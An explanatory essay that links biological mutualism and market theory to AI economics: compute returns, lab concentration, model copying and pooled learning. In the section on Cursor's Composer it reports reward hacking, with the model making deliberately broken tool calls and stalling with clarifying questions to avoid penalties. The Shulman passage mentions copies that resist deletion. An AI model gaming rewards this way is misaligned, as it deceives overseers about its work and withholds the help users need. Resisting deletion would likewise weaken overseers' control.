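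The researchers grew barrel clover, *Medicago truncatula*, with three closely related fungi, one of which, *Glomus intraradices*, passes on more phosphorus than the other two. They exposed the plants to carbon dioxide containing carbon-13, then extracted RNA from the roots, separated it by fungal species and measured how much of the carbon had reached each one. The species that supplied more phosphorus had received more carbon.

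Different species might have attracted carbon for reasons unrelated to phosphorus, so the next experiments compared fungi of the same species. In Petri dishes with three compartments, roots could connect to fungi that had phosphorus and to fungi that had none. *G. intraradices* received significantly more carbon when it had phosphorus to supply. For the less cooperative *G. aggregatum*, extra phosphorus made no significant difference, probably because this fungus stored much of it in a long-chain form that plants can't use.

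The researchers then reversed the test by connecting a fungus to roots with plenty of sugar and to roots with little. Both fungal species moved more phosphorus to the sugar-rich roots. Kiers and colleagues concluded that control runs in both directions, so the plant cannot "enslave" the fungus. Discover's *The world's biggest market (and it's underground)* contrasts this with rhizobia, bacteria that live in the roots of beans and related plants and supply the plants with nitrogen. A rhizobium that has settled in a root can't move to another plant. If it supplies too little nitrogen, the plant can cut its oxygen, and the rhizobium can't retaliate.

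In *Options of partners improve carbon for phosphorus trade*, Argüello, O'Brien and colleagues (2016) divided plants' root systems in two and found that the exchange of carbon for phosphorus improved when plants had more than one fungus to trade with.

### Doubts about how general the rewards are

In *From invitation to eviction*, Korai, Korai and colleagues (2026) use the word "sanction" only when a fungus contributes less, the plant treats it worse as a result, and the fungus then grows or reproduces less. Sending one fungus less carbon than another is therefore not enough to count as a sanction. The researchers find too little direct evidence that plants respond to the performance of individual points of contact with a fungus. This weakens the claim that rewards keep the partnership stable, because rewards can do so only if fungi that contribute less leave fewer descendants.

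Plants may also be responding to nutrients rather than to partners. *Digging Deeper*, a review of the mycorrhizas common on forest trees, describes an experiment on pines in which root tips with more nitrogen received more carbon, even when they had no fungus on them. A plant that feeds whichever roots are finding nitrogen would appear to reward the fungi that supply it. This could still favor fungi that supply more nitrogen, but the plant would not need to distinguish one fungus from another.

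*Mechanisms of cooperation in the plants-arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi-bacteria continuum* (2025) discusses market theory alongside a rival account, the "surplus carbon" hypothesis, under which plants release carbon that they have captured but can't use for growth. If they do, plants lose little by supplying some of the carbon that fungi receive, and the amount need not depend on what each fungus delivers.

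The benefit to the plant varies with the soil and, Korai and colleagues report, with the species involved and the plant's stage of growth. The 2011 experiments are good evidence that both partners can respond to what they receive, at least in the combinations tested, but weaker evidence that this response holds the partnership together worldwide. Researchers dispute what keeps the exchange from breaking down, but in either case plants and fungi specialize and exchange resources without fusing.

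### Losing a function that neighbors supply

Trade between species is hard to start. As *Biological market theory and comparative advantage* (2021) explains, neither species benefits from producing a surplus until the other has something to give in return, and the two are unlikely to start producing one at the same time and place by chance. At least one of them probably already had a surplus for another reason, for example because a substance leaked out of its cells.

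Leaks can also create dependence without any trade. The Black Queen hypothesis, named after the card that players of Hearts try to avoid, applies to functions that take resources to perform and whose benefits leak to neighbors. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* describes how this dependence evolves in microbes. A mutant that loses the genes for such a function saves the resources and still benefits from what its neighbors leak, so the mutants spread. As they become common, the supply shrinks, and eventually losing the function is no longer an advantage.

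Suppose a full supply of some nutrient adds 10 to a cell's fitness, and making it subtracts 2. A cell that makes its own gets 8. A mutant that can't make it gets 10 × h, where h is the share of cells that still make it. At h = 0.9 the mutant gets 9 and spreads, at 0.7 it gets 7 and declines, and h settles at 0.8. If only half of each producer's output leaks out, the mutant gets at most 5, so losing the function is never an advantage.

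Measurements on the gut bacterium *E. coli* support the point about leakage. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* (2026) tracked single cells that had lost the ability to make an amino acid. Their normal neighbors leaked so little that the mutants grew poorly, and mutants that clustered together did even worse because they used up the same small supply. The mutants gained an advantage only when amino acids were added or when leakage passed a threshold.

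The case that inspired the hypothesis is *Prochlorococcus*, the most numerous photosynthetic microbe in the open ocean. It has lost catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, and relies on its neighbors to keep nearby peroxide levels low. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* (2025) reports that some of this protection comes from species that compete with it. *Prochlorococcus* therefore depends on many other microbes, including rivals, without sharing an interest with any one of them.

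This is why *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* (2024) distinguishes such dependence from cooperation. A helper in a Black Queen relationship may gain nothing from helping, and the partners need not be related. In Deacon's account, redundant abilities decay, whereas in Black Queen relationships losing them is an immediate advantage. In both accounts, needing others does not give the partners the same interests.

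### Inherited partners and partners from the surroundings

Partners' interests are closer when they reproduce together. Suppose a bacterium living in an insect can double its own output by taking food that would have gone into the insect's eggs, so that the insect lays 5 eggs instead of 10. If the bacterium reaches new hosts only through the eggs, taking the food halves the number of hosts it reaches. If it spreads by leaving the insect and infecting other insects, taking the food may double the number of hosts it reaches.

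Bacteria can pass from a host to its offspring, which biologists call vertical transmission, or reach new hosts from the surroundings or from unrelated hosts, which they call horizontal transmission. Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, compared the two in 106 partnerships between beneficial bacteria and hosts including insects, plants, fungi and worms. They collected experiments in which researchers had removed the bacteria, and estimated how much the host depended on them from the drop in its fitness, measured by, for example, its survival or number of offspring.

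| Bacteria removed | Average drop in host fitness |
|---|---|
| Inherited, all functions | 52% |
| From the surroundings, all functions | 21% |
| Inherited, supplying nutrients | 61% |
| From the surroundings, supplying nutrients | 19% |

Losing inherited bacteria that supply nutrients harmed hosts about three times as much as losing those that defend against enemies. A host needs vitamins in every generation but may not meet a particular parasite. The estimate for defensive bacteria is less reliable because their measured benefit depends on how many enemies the experimenter introduces.

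The size of the gap between inherited and other bacteria is uncertain. After Fisher and colleagues allowed for shared ancestry, their estimates were 37 and 39 percentage points, but the 95% credible intervals ran from about 68 points to 8 or 9 points in the opposite direction. The comparison also can't establish whether inheritance leads to dependence or hosts that already need a bacterium evolve reliable ways of passing it on. In the 54 partnerships whose age the researchers could estimate, age had no detectable association with dependence.

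Inheritance might also work by changing how the bacteria interact with each other. Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019), in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, point out that it tends to make the bacteria inside one host close relatives, which favors cooperation among them regardless of any interest they share with the host. Hosts benefit because unrelated strains may waste resources poisoning one another, so in the model in *Microbial warfare and the evolution of symbiosis* (2022), hosts can evolve such tight control over which bacteria they carry that transmission becomes effectively vertical. Shared reproduction may therefore begin with one partner controlling the other.

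Dependence varies even within a single type of partnership. Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018), in *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, paired the single-celled *Paramecium bursaria* with algae that live inside it. In some pairs, both partners could live apart, while in others one or both needed the other.

### When partners fuse and when they keep trading

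Fisher and colleagues' exceptions help separate the effects of dependence from those of inheritance. The giant tubeworm *Riftia pachyptila* can't live without the bacteria that feed it, yet every generation picks them up from the sea. Aphids reliably pass the defensive bacterium *Regiella insecticola* to their young but suffer no appreciable loss without it.

| Partnership | Inherited? | Can the host do without its partner? | Outcome |
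|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and mycorrhizal fungi | no | varies | exchange |
| Tubeworm and its bacteria | no | no | separate organisms |
| Aphids and *Regiella* | yes | yes | separate organisms |
| Host cell and mitochondria | yes | almost never | one individual |

Mitochondria now pass only from a cell to its descendants, but in some accounts their partnership with the host cell began as an exchange of chemicals between neighboring microbes. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* describes how Black Queen losses could have deepened the dependence, but it also notes that microbial mats contain many species and that cheats are bound to appear in them. Exchange may have preceded this fusion, but plants and mycorrhizal fungi have exchanged nutrients for hundreds of millions of years without fusing.

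The evidence for fusion is strongest where partners reproduce only together and neither can live alone, conditions that make fusion possible but don't guarantee it. Exchange tends to last where partners reproduce separately, the gains continue, and both sides have other partners available. Having alternatives protects a partner because it can switch, whereas a mitochondrion is a safe partner largely because it can't leave. The role of choice is less certain, since Fisher and colleagues compared routes of transmission and did not measure how many partners each side could choose from.

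An AI system that relies on another company's model for some task is dependent in roughly the way the tubeworm is. If its owner can replace that model with a competitor's, either system can also be kept and copied without the other. If developers always copied, updated and retired the two as a single product, their prospects would be tied together, which is closer to how mitochondria are inherited.

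## Returns to computing power when one trained model runs as many copies

In the best data on insect colonies, a colony twice the size produces about twice as much, or slightly less. The case for increasing returns is stronger for AI developers, because they can train a model once and then run as many copies as their chips allow. Developers often train their most advanced models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, but a running copy needs only a few dozen. In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, an AI research organization, calculated how large the resulting gain could be.

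### What happens when all compute doubles

T is training compute, the computation a developer uses to make a model, and I is inference compute, the computation it uses to run the model. The output f(T, I) could be lines of code or any other work the model does. The derivation needs two assumptions.

The first assumption is that output is proportional to inference compute. Twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where T is training compute, I is inference compute, and g(T) is the output per unit of inference compute.

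The second is that a developer can swap one kind of compute for the other. It can save on training and let the model reason at length, or have it write several answers and pick the best, which uses more inference compute. It can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so that each answer costs less to run. In symbols,

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × xᶜ).

Cutting training compute by a factor of x leaves output unchanged if inference compute rises by a factor of xᶜ. After a tenfold cut in training compute, inference compute must rise tenfold if c = 1, but only about threefold if c = 0.5.

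Since x can be any number, set it equal to T. Then f(T, I) = f(1, I × Tᶜ), and by the first assumption this equals g(1) × I × Tᶜ. Because g(1) is a constant,

output ∝ I × Tᶜ.

Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2ᶜ, or 2¹⁺ᶜ.

| | Training compute | Inference compute | Output if c = 1 | Output if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the copies | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
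| Twice the training | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

Running more copies brings only constant returns. The increasing returns come from training, because a better model makes every copy more productive without using more computing power per copy.

The formula also implies that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the most output by using c/(1 + c) of it for training, or half if c = 1. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between running models and research and development. This is weak evidence that c is near 1, because most research compute probably goes to experiments rather than final training runs, and OpenAI is also investing in models it will sell later.

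### How far the increasing returns extend

Erdil and Besiroglu take c to be around 1, based on earlier work at Epoch AI, but with substantial uncertainty. They also say that more of one kind of compute can usually make up for less of the other only within a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Increasing returns can survive this limit. Suppose c = 1 and the swap works only while training compute is between one and four times inference compute. A developer starts with 1 unit of each. It could get the same output from 2 units of training and half a unit of inference, which is as far as the range allows. If it now runs four times as many copies, it has 2 units of each and four times its original output, and it has never left the range. (The formula in the original post for the size of such a step has an exponent of 1 + c where the argument needs 1/(1 + c), but the conclusion still holds.)

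Increasing returns cannot continue forever. A model needs at least about one arithmetic operation to produce a token, which is a word or part of a word. If output kept growing faster than compute, the compute per token would eventually fall below that minimum. So for any product, training beyond some amount brings no meaningful improvement, and increasing returns last only for some number of doublings of compute before that point.

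The calculation also holds prices constant. If a developer quadruples its output but has to halve its price to sell it all, its revenue only doubles, as it would with constant returns and a stable price. Falling prices are a realistic concern, since Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

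Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and all output goes into more chips. Each time the stock of chips and the training compute both double, the growth rate is multiplied by 2ᶜ. They call the model a toy, partly because output is unlikely to keep rising in proportion to the number of AI workers. If rival firms followed the same equations, a firm with twice the training compute would grow 2ᶜ times as fast, and its lead would keep widening.

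### Two labs that merge and two that share a model

Suppose two AI labs each have 1 unit of training compute and 1 unit of inference compute, and c = 1. If each trains its own model, each produces 1 unit of output, for a total of 2. If they merge, they can train one model with 2 units and run it with 2 units, which produces 4. In general, n equal labs working separately together produce n⁻ᶜ times the output of one merged lab.

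| Output of separate labs, as a share of one merged lab's | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| Five labs | 67% | 45% | 20% |

The whole gain from merging comes from training one model instead of two, and the labs can do that without merging. One lab could train a model with all its chips, 2 units, and license it to the other, which would run it with its own 2 units. Output would again be 4. Either lab alone would produce 1, so any deal that gives both of them more than 1 leaves both better off. The labs would still have separate owners and customers, and could have different goals.

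Firms already make deals like this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's models on their own computers for their cloud customers and give OpenAI a share of the revenue. When a developer publishes its model's weights, the license can be free.

A lab that licenses another lab's model and has stopped training its own is in a weak position if the licensor raises the fee or refuses to renew. Merging with the licensor would remove this risk, but so might having a second model to switch to.

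### Why the market might tip toward one developer

Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) explains why the market for general-purpose AI models could end up with very few suppliers. Training a model costs a lot, running it costs little, and adapting it to each use adds a smaller fixed cost. They estimate that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. When they wrote, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens of text from GPT-4o, which was probably close to the cost of producing them. A developer with Google's training cost and OpenAI's running costs would have to sell 13 trillion tokens before its training cost per token fell below its running cost per token.

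Spending on compute to train the most advanced models had also grown about threefold per year, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. Suppose customers pay 1,000 a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer needs 100 a year for training. Ten developers can then survive. If training costs triple and the market doubles each year, only six can survive after one year and four after two. If the market grows as fast as training costs, the number stays at ten. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would grow faster.

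One concern is tipping, where a market with many competitors ends up with one or a few. In the early 2000s, several digital platform markets went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before a few firms came to dominate. Economists attribute this to economies of scale and scope, network effects (each user gains when others join), the data that users generate, and users' reluctance to switch. Network effects are much weaker for AI models, because one person using ChatGPT gains little when another signs up. User data improves the models but is not the main source of their quality. The closest parallels between AI and these platforms are therefore economies of scale and scope and users' reluctance to switch.

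AI also has a feedback loop that platforms lack. A lab with better models than its rivals can use them to write code and do research, which helps it build the next model sooner. If further progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader's advantage could keep growing.

Vertical integration, in which a firm also owns its suppliers or distributors, could concentrate the market too. Google designs its own AI chips and puts its models into Gmail and its office software. A cloud company that owns a model developer could deny computing power to rival developers or charge them more. But integration can also lower prices, because two separate firms would each add a markup. It also protects a firm that has invested in equipment useful to only one partner.

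A September 2023 draft by Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 was far ahead. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, accounted for 69% of spending. When Korinek and Vipra published the paper in November 2024, though, they found fierce competition. Sixteen labs had models that outranked the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers, and people preferred the top model's answer to the fourth-ranked model's only about 58% of the time. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had the third-ranked model within 17 months.

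Prices barely covered running costs, which resembles Bertrand competition, where firms selling nearly identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. That price leaves nothing to cover training, so either investors cover the losses, as they did in 2024, or firms drop out. Korinek and Vipra suggest that rising training costs played an important role that year when Microsoft, Amazon and Google took on key staff and technology from three smaller developers, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai.

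### How concentrated development is in 2026

No single developer had established a lasting lead by 2026. Epoch AI tracks which model scores highest on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

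These figures count models rather than companies. For instance, OpenAI held the lead for 194 days in a row, first with o1-mini and then with o1. Any increase in the estimated score also counts as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. With a stricter rule, some leads would be longer, but the top companies would still be close together. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a 164, while Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering.

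Open-weight models are also close behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. A stricter test of when one model has caught up with another gives a gap of six months. The true gap could be larger still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading developers don't always release their best models. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months.

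Compute is harder to come by than a competitive model. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power, and Epoch AI estimates how much five leading developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
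| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had 15–20%, were growing faster than the rest of the industry. If two companies with a 20% share grew their compute fourfold per year while the world's tripled, they would hold about 80% of the total within five years. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and Epoch AI doubts that growth at this pace can last without dramatic economic change.

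Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. But demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply when Epoch AI compared them in May.

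### Why several developers persist

The estimates of compute use make it seem surprising that the labs remain separate. If each of the five labs puts the same share of its compute into training and the formula holds at this scale, their combined output is less than half of what one merged lab with their total compute would produce. It is only about 22% with c = 1 and 47% with c = 0.5. If those figures were right, merging or sharing one model would at least double output.

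The gain is probably smaller than that, because the formula treats every lab's training as entirely separate. A lab can learn from its rivals' research, hire their staff or train on their models' outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much this helps developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute, a group that includes many Chinese and open-weight developers.

The strongest help comes from distillation, in the loose sense of training a model on text that a stronger model has written. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. The evidence on savings is incomplete, but Epoch AI thinks distillation might make a developer's training compute several times as effective. If c = 1, a lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute gets 10% as much output as the leader from each unit of inference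 compute. If distillation makes its training three times as effective, that rises to 30%. With c = 0.5, it rises from 32% to 55%.

Distillation becomes less effective as the student model gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with almost as many active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses for each token) scored 72.6%, and one with about 4% as many scored 28.9%. Some skills also take a lot of trial and error, which a model can't get from reading another model's answers.

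Ideas also spread without distillation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead with a new method, and the others work out the method and catch up.

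These routes help followers catch up more than overtake. The leaders can also copy the followers, hire their researchers and read their published work. Epoch AI concludes that developers with ten times less compute probably can't make up the whole difference. This fits the record as of 2026. Epoch AI reports that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

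Borrowed ideas therefore explain the followers' progress better than they explain why several companies stay at the front. Those companies can all pay for very large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Revenue pays for some of this. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Much of the money comes from large technology companies, some of which back more than one developer. Korinek and Vipra list Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, among the investors in Anthropic.

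A developer that has fallen behind in sales can still earn money by renting out its chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also rents capacity to Google. Renting lets the chips go to whichever developer has the most use for them without either company taking over the other.

The chip shortage probably also helps smaller developers survive. If demand exceeds what the leading developer can serve, its rivals can sell to the remaining customers. The leader also has less reason to cut prices, because it couldn't serve many more customers. Epoch AI estimated in May that GPU rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026. Price competition may be less ruinous for developers than in 2024, but it could intensify again if supply catches up with demand.

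Antitrust law is another obstacle to merging. In July 2024, American, British and EU competition authorities issued a joint statement that raised concerns about AI markets and partnerships between firms. Korinek and Vipra report that antitrust scrutiny had made large technology companies wary of buying AI firms outright. This explains why some labs stay separate even where merging would be more efficient, so the number of labs alone is not evidence that c is small.

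The balance could change if leading developers kept their strongest models to themselves or selected customers, because distillation works only when rivals can access a model's outputs. A developer could also use a withheld model to speed up its own research, as in Korinek and Vipra's feedback loop. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gains from using AI in AI research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

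## Copying and shared learning among AI instances

In the formula for returns to computing power, the trained model is fixed and the developer varies how much to run it. AI systems also have two advantages over people in how they acquire skills. First, each new apprentice has to learn a trade from the beginning, but a new copy of a trained model has all the skills of the original and needs only the computing power to run it. Second, colleagues can teach each other only part of what they learn at work, whereas a developer can pool learning by training one set of weights on the experience of many instances and then running all of them on the updated weights.

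Copying makes more training worth paying for. Suppose specialist training costs $10 million. Few employers would spend that on one worker, but spread over 10,000 copies of an AI system, it comes to $1,000 each. The training can then be worthwhile even if each copy rarely needs the expertise.

### Emulated brains as superorganisms

The early arguments about copying concerned brain emulations, hypothetical programs that would reproduce a particular human brain closely enough to do its work. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favor groups of copies whose members accept deletion to advance the group's aims.

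An owner could save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The owner could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. A copy that cared about its own survival would resist deletion, so lineages that accept it would produce more. Once copying has pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let these lineages outbid others for computers.

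Deletion would also keep copies loyal. An owner could test a saved emulation's motives thoroughly, and every copy would start with the same ones. Experience might change those motives, but not by much if each copy were deleted after a short time. Shulman suggests that such copies could staff a police force or an army. Rival superorganisms could also enforce treaties through joint inspection teams with copies from each side, and could form a singleton by extending these arrangements. Forming a singleton this way depends on trust between different lineages rather than on gains from size. Shulman's talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, also from 2010, extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

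Developers already start and end sessions with current AI models as they please, so they get most of the benefit of disposable copies whether or not the copies share a goal or are willing to sacrifice themselves.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains more efficiently. For example, an emulation could agree before copying itself that each copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. He also doubts that shared values bring much coordination at large scales. Firms and families share values more than nations do, and even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly.

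Hanson's strongest objection concerns learning. If copies adapt to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that has all their adaptations. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist in that task. An owner who avoids this by running only short-lived copies of one central mind gives up much of what those copies could have learned. He does expect a "natural efficient scale of training", at which all workers in some range of tasks are copies of one highly trained emulation. These workers would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but he sees no reason for this to extend to the whole economy.

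*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes such an economy. All the copies of one person form a clan, and the 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages. Short-lived copies do most of the work, which cuts costs by a factor of two or three but loses the chance to learn from that work. Members of a clan trust each other more than identical twins do today. Yet firms remain separate from clans and need strong policies against clan nepotism, and teams mix different sources of information and ways of thinking. In this scenario, copying concentrates the supply of labor without making the economy a single agent.

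### AI collectives and automated firms

In *AGIs as collectives*, AI researcher Richard Ngo applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human. He expects that even a developer that trains only one AGI will make many copies to get more work done, and will connect them so that they can share new knowledge. The group might then be able to do far more than any of its members. Ngo thinks it would probably be less goal-directed than a single system of equal ability, because its members may have conflicting goals. But he warns that competition among members could push the group toward dangerous behavior.

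The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Erdil and Besiroglu. He imagines Google run by "mega-Sundar", an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of it replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review all the code and handle the negotiations. The central model keeps creating specialized copies and absorbing what they learn, through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. Firms could also copy whole teams that have worked well together.

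Patel is only 25% confident that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Copying skills is the best-supported part, since developers do it every day. Hanson doubted the step of reabsorbing what specialized copies have learned. Patel also assumes that copies of the chief executive would have no aims that conflict with the company's, but having the same skills doesn't establish that.

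### How developers pool experience

In practice, pooling happens through a training cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the cycle that Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, uses for its model Composer. The cycle uses reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model to make rewarded behavior more likely.

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
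2. Software converts users' responses into rewards, based partly on the edits the model makes to their code.
3. A training step calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become worse at anything important.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes out to users, and the cycle starts again.

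Training happens centrally on records from all instances, and every instance then runs on the new weights. The instances don't merge their memories with each other. One cycle takes about five hours, so copies never have time to drift far apart. This mostly avoids Hanson's problem, but it also leaves the copies little room to specialize. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organizations or kinds of work.

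Pooling is useful here because one user's response reveals very little. Suppose the average response favors a certain change by 0.01 on some scale, while individual responses vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The average of n responses then has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so it takes 40,000 responses for the signal to be twice as large as the noise. An instance that gets 20 responses a day would need almost five and a half years to collect that many, while a thousand instances pooling their responses would need two days. Jackson and colleagues report that their signal is noisy and that they need large batches to see progress.

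Users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits than they had with the previous version, and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, and the company measured them itself. The product also has many users and usually gets feedback within an hour, so pooling should be slower for work whose results take months to judge.

Pooling can spread bad lessons too. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its Composer model had called a software tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. A trick like this may stay with the human worker who finds it, but training on pooled records puts it into every copy of a model.

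Robots can learn in a similar cycle. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends recording successes, failures and human takeovers, updating the model offline and releasing it only after it passes tests on both new and old tasks.

### A thousand instances and a quarter of the error

More experience usually helps less and less. Suppose a model's error rate falls with experience E according to

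error ∝ E^(−0.2).

If 1,000 instances pool equal amounts of experience, each has 1,000 times as much to learn from, and its error rate is about a quarter (1,000^(−0.2) ≈ 0.25) of what it would be if it learned alone.

| Instances pooling their experience | Error rate compared with one instance alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 32 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 6% |

Halving the error takes 32 times as much experience. The first 31 additional instances cut the error to half that of a single instance, and the next 968 cut it only to about a quarter. The real exponent varies by task, and the calculation assumes that each instance contributes something new. If they all handle the same routine requests, the effective experience is smaller.

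A fourfold improvement is still valuable because all 1,000 instances get it. If each instance would make 100 errors a month learning alone, pooling reduces the total from 100,000 to 25,000. Pooling also saves time, because one instance would need 1,000 months to gather what the group gathers in one.

But pooling within several companies captures most of this gain. If five companies have 200 instances each and pool only their own records, each company's error rate is 35% of the rate for an instance learning alone, compared with 25% if all 1,000 instances were pooled. The ratio between the two rates is 5^0.2, or about 1.38. Companies could close this gap by exchanging records or buying a model that one of them had trained on everyone's data.

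### When customer data becomes a market advantage

Economists call it data-enabled learning when a firm improves its product with data from its customers. The improvement may attract more customers, who supply more data, so a small lead could grow. Whether the lead grows depends on how quickly learning slows down and how strongly customers respond to quality.

If two firms' error rates follow the same formula and the leader has R times as many customers as the follower, the follower's error rate is R^0.2 times the leader's. If customers respond to an error ratio of x by splitting xᵏ to 1 in the leader's favor, the next ratio of customers is R^(0.2k), so the lead grows only if k is above 5. With a 60–40 split, R starts at 1.5. In the next round, it falls to about 1.28 if k is 3 and rises to 2.25 if k is 10. With a steeper learning curve, such as one with an exponent of −0.5, the lead grows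 whenever k is above 2.

This model ignores old data, which would help an established firm. It also ignores factors other than data that affect quality. Korinek and Vipra judged that user data was not the main source of AI models' quality, which suggests that the feedback loop is weaker than in this model. Data may matter more in specialized markets. Patel expects that once firms can copy skilled labor at will, proprietary knowledge and data will become their main protection against competitors. He writes that General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers but couldn't get Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving data used to train it.

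It also matters who benefits from the learning. If a system learns to write better code from one customer's work, every customer gains, and a firm with many customers has an advantage in winning new ones. If it learns only that customer's habits, the customer finds it harder to leave, but the firm becomes no more attractive to anyone else. A market with this second kind of learning can have many suppliers, each with customers who rarely switch. Customers don't have to share goals in either case. Two rival banks may each benefit from what a developer learns by serving the other, although each may refuse to let the developer train on its records because its rival would benefit.

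### What agents still can't learn on the job

Most deployed AI agents don't change their weights as they work. They learn by keeping notes, records of past attempts, and reusable instructions, which they read before the next task. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that a fixed model with this kind of external memory succeeded 2.6 times as often as one that could only search an unchanging set of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. This memory is easy to copy, so it gives AI instances another way to pool experience, but a model can only read a limited amount at a time.

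Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared two ways for a model to learn from experience, rereading its past attempts and updating its weights. They gave a small model 109 tasks from four environments, such as a code repository or a database, and scored it on each task before letting it learn from that task. Without learning, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Rereading raised this to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning on its weights raised it only to 51.6%. With rereading, the model often skipped checking the details of the current task, and weight training partly restored these checks. The experiment covers one model learning in one environment at a time, so it doesn't measure what many instances could gain by pooling what they learn.

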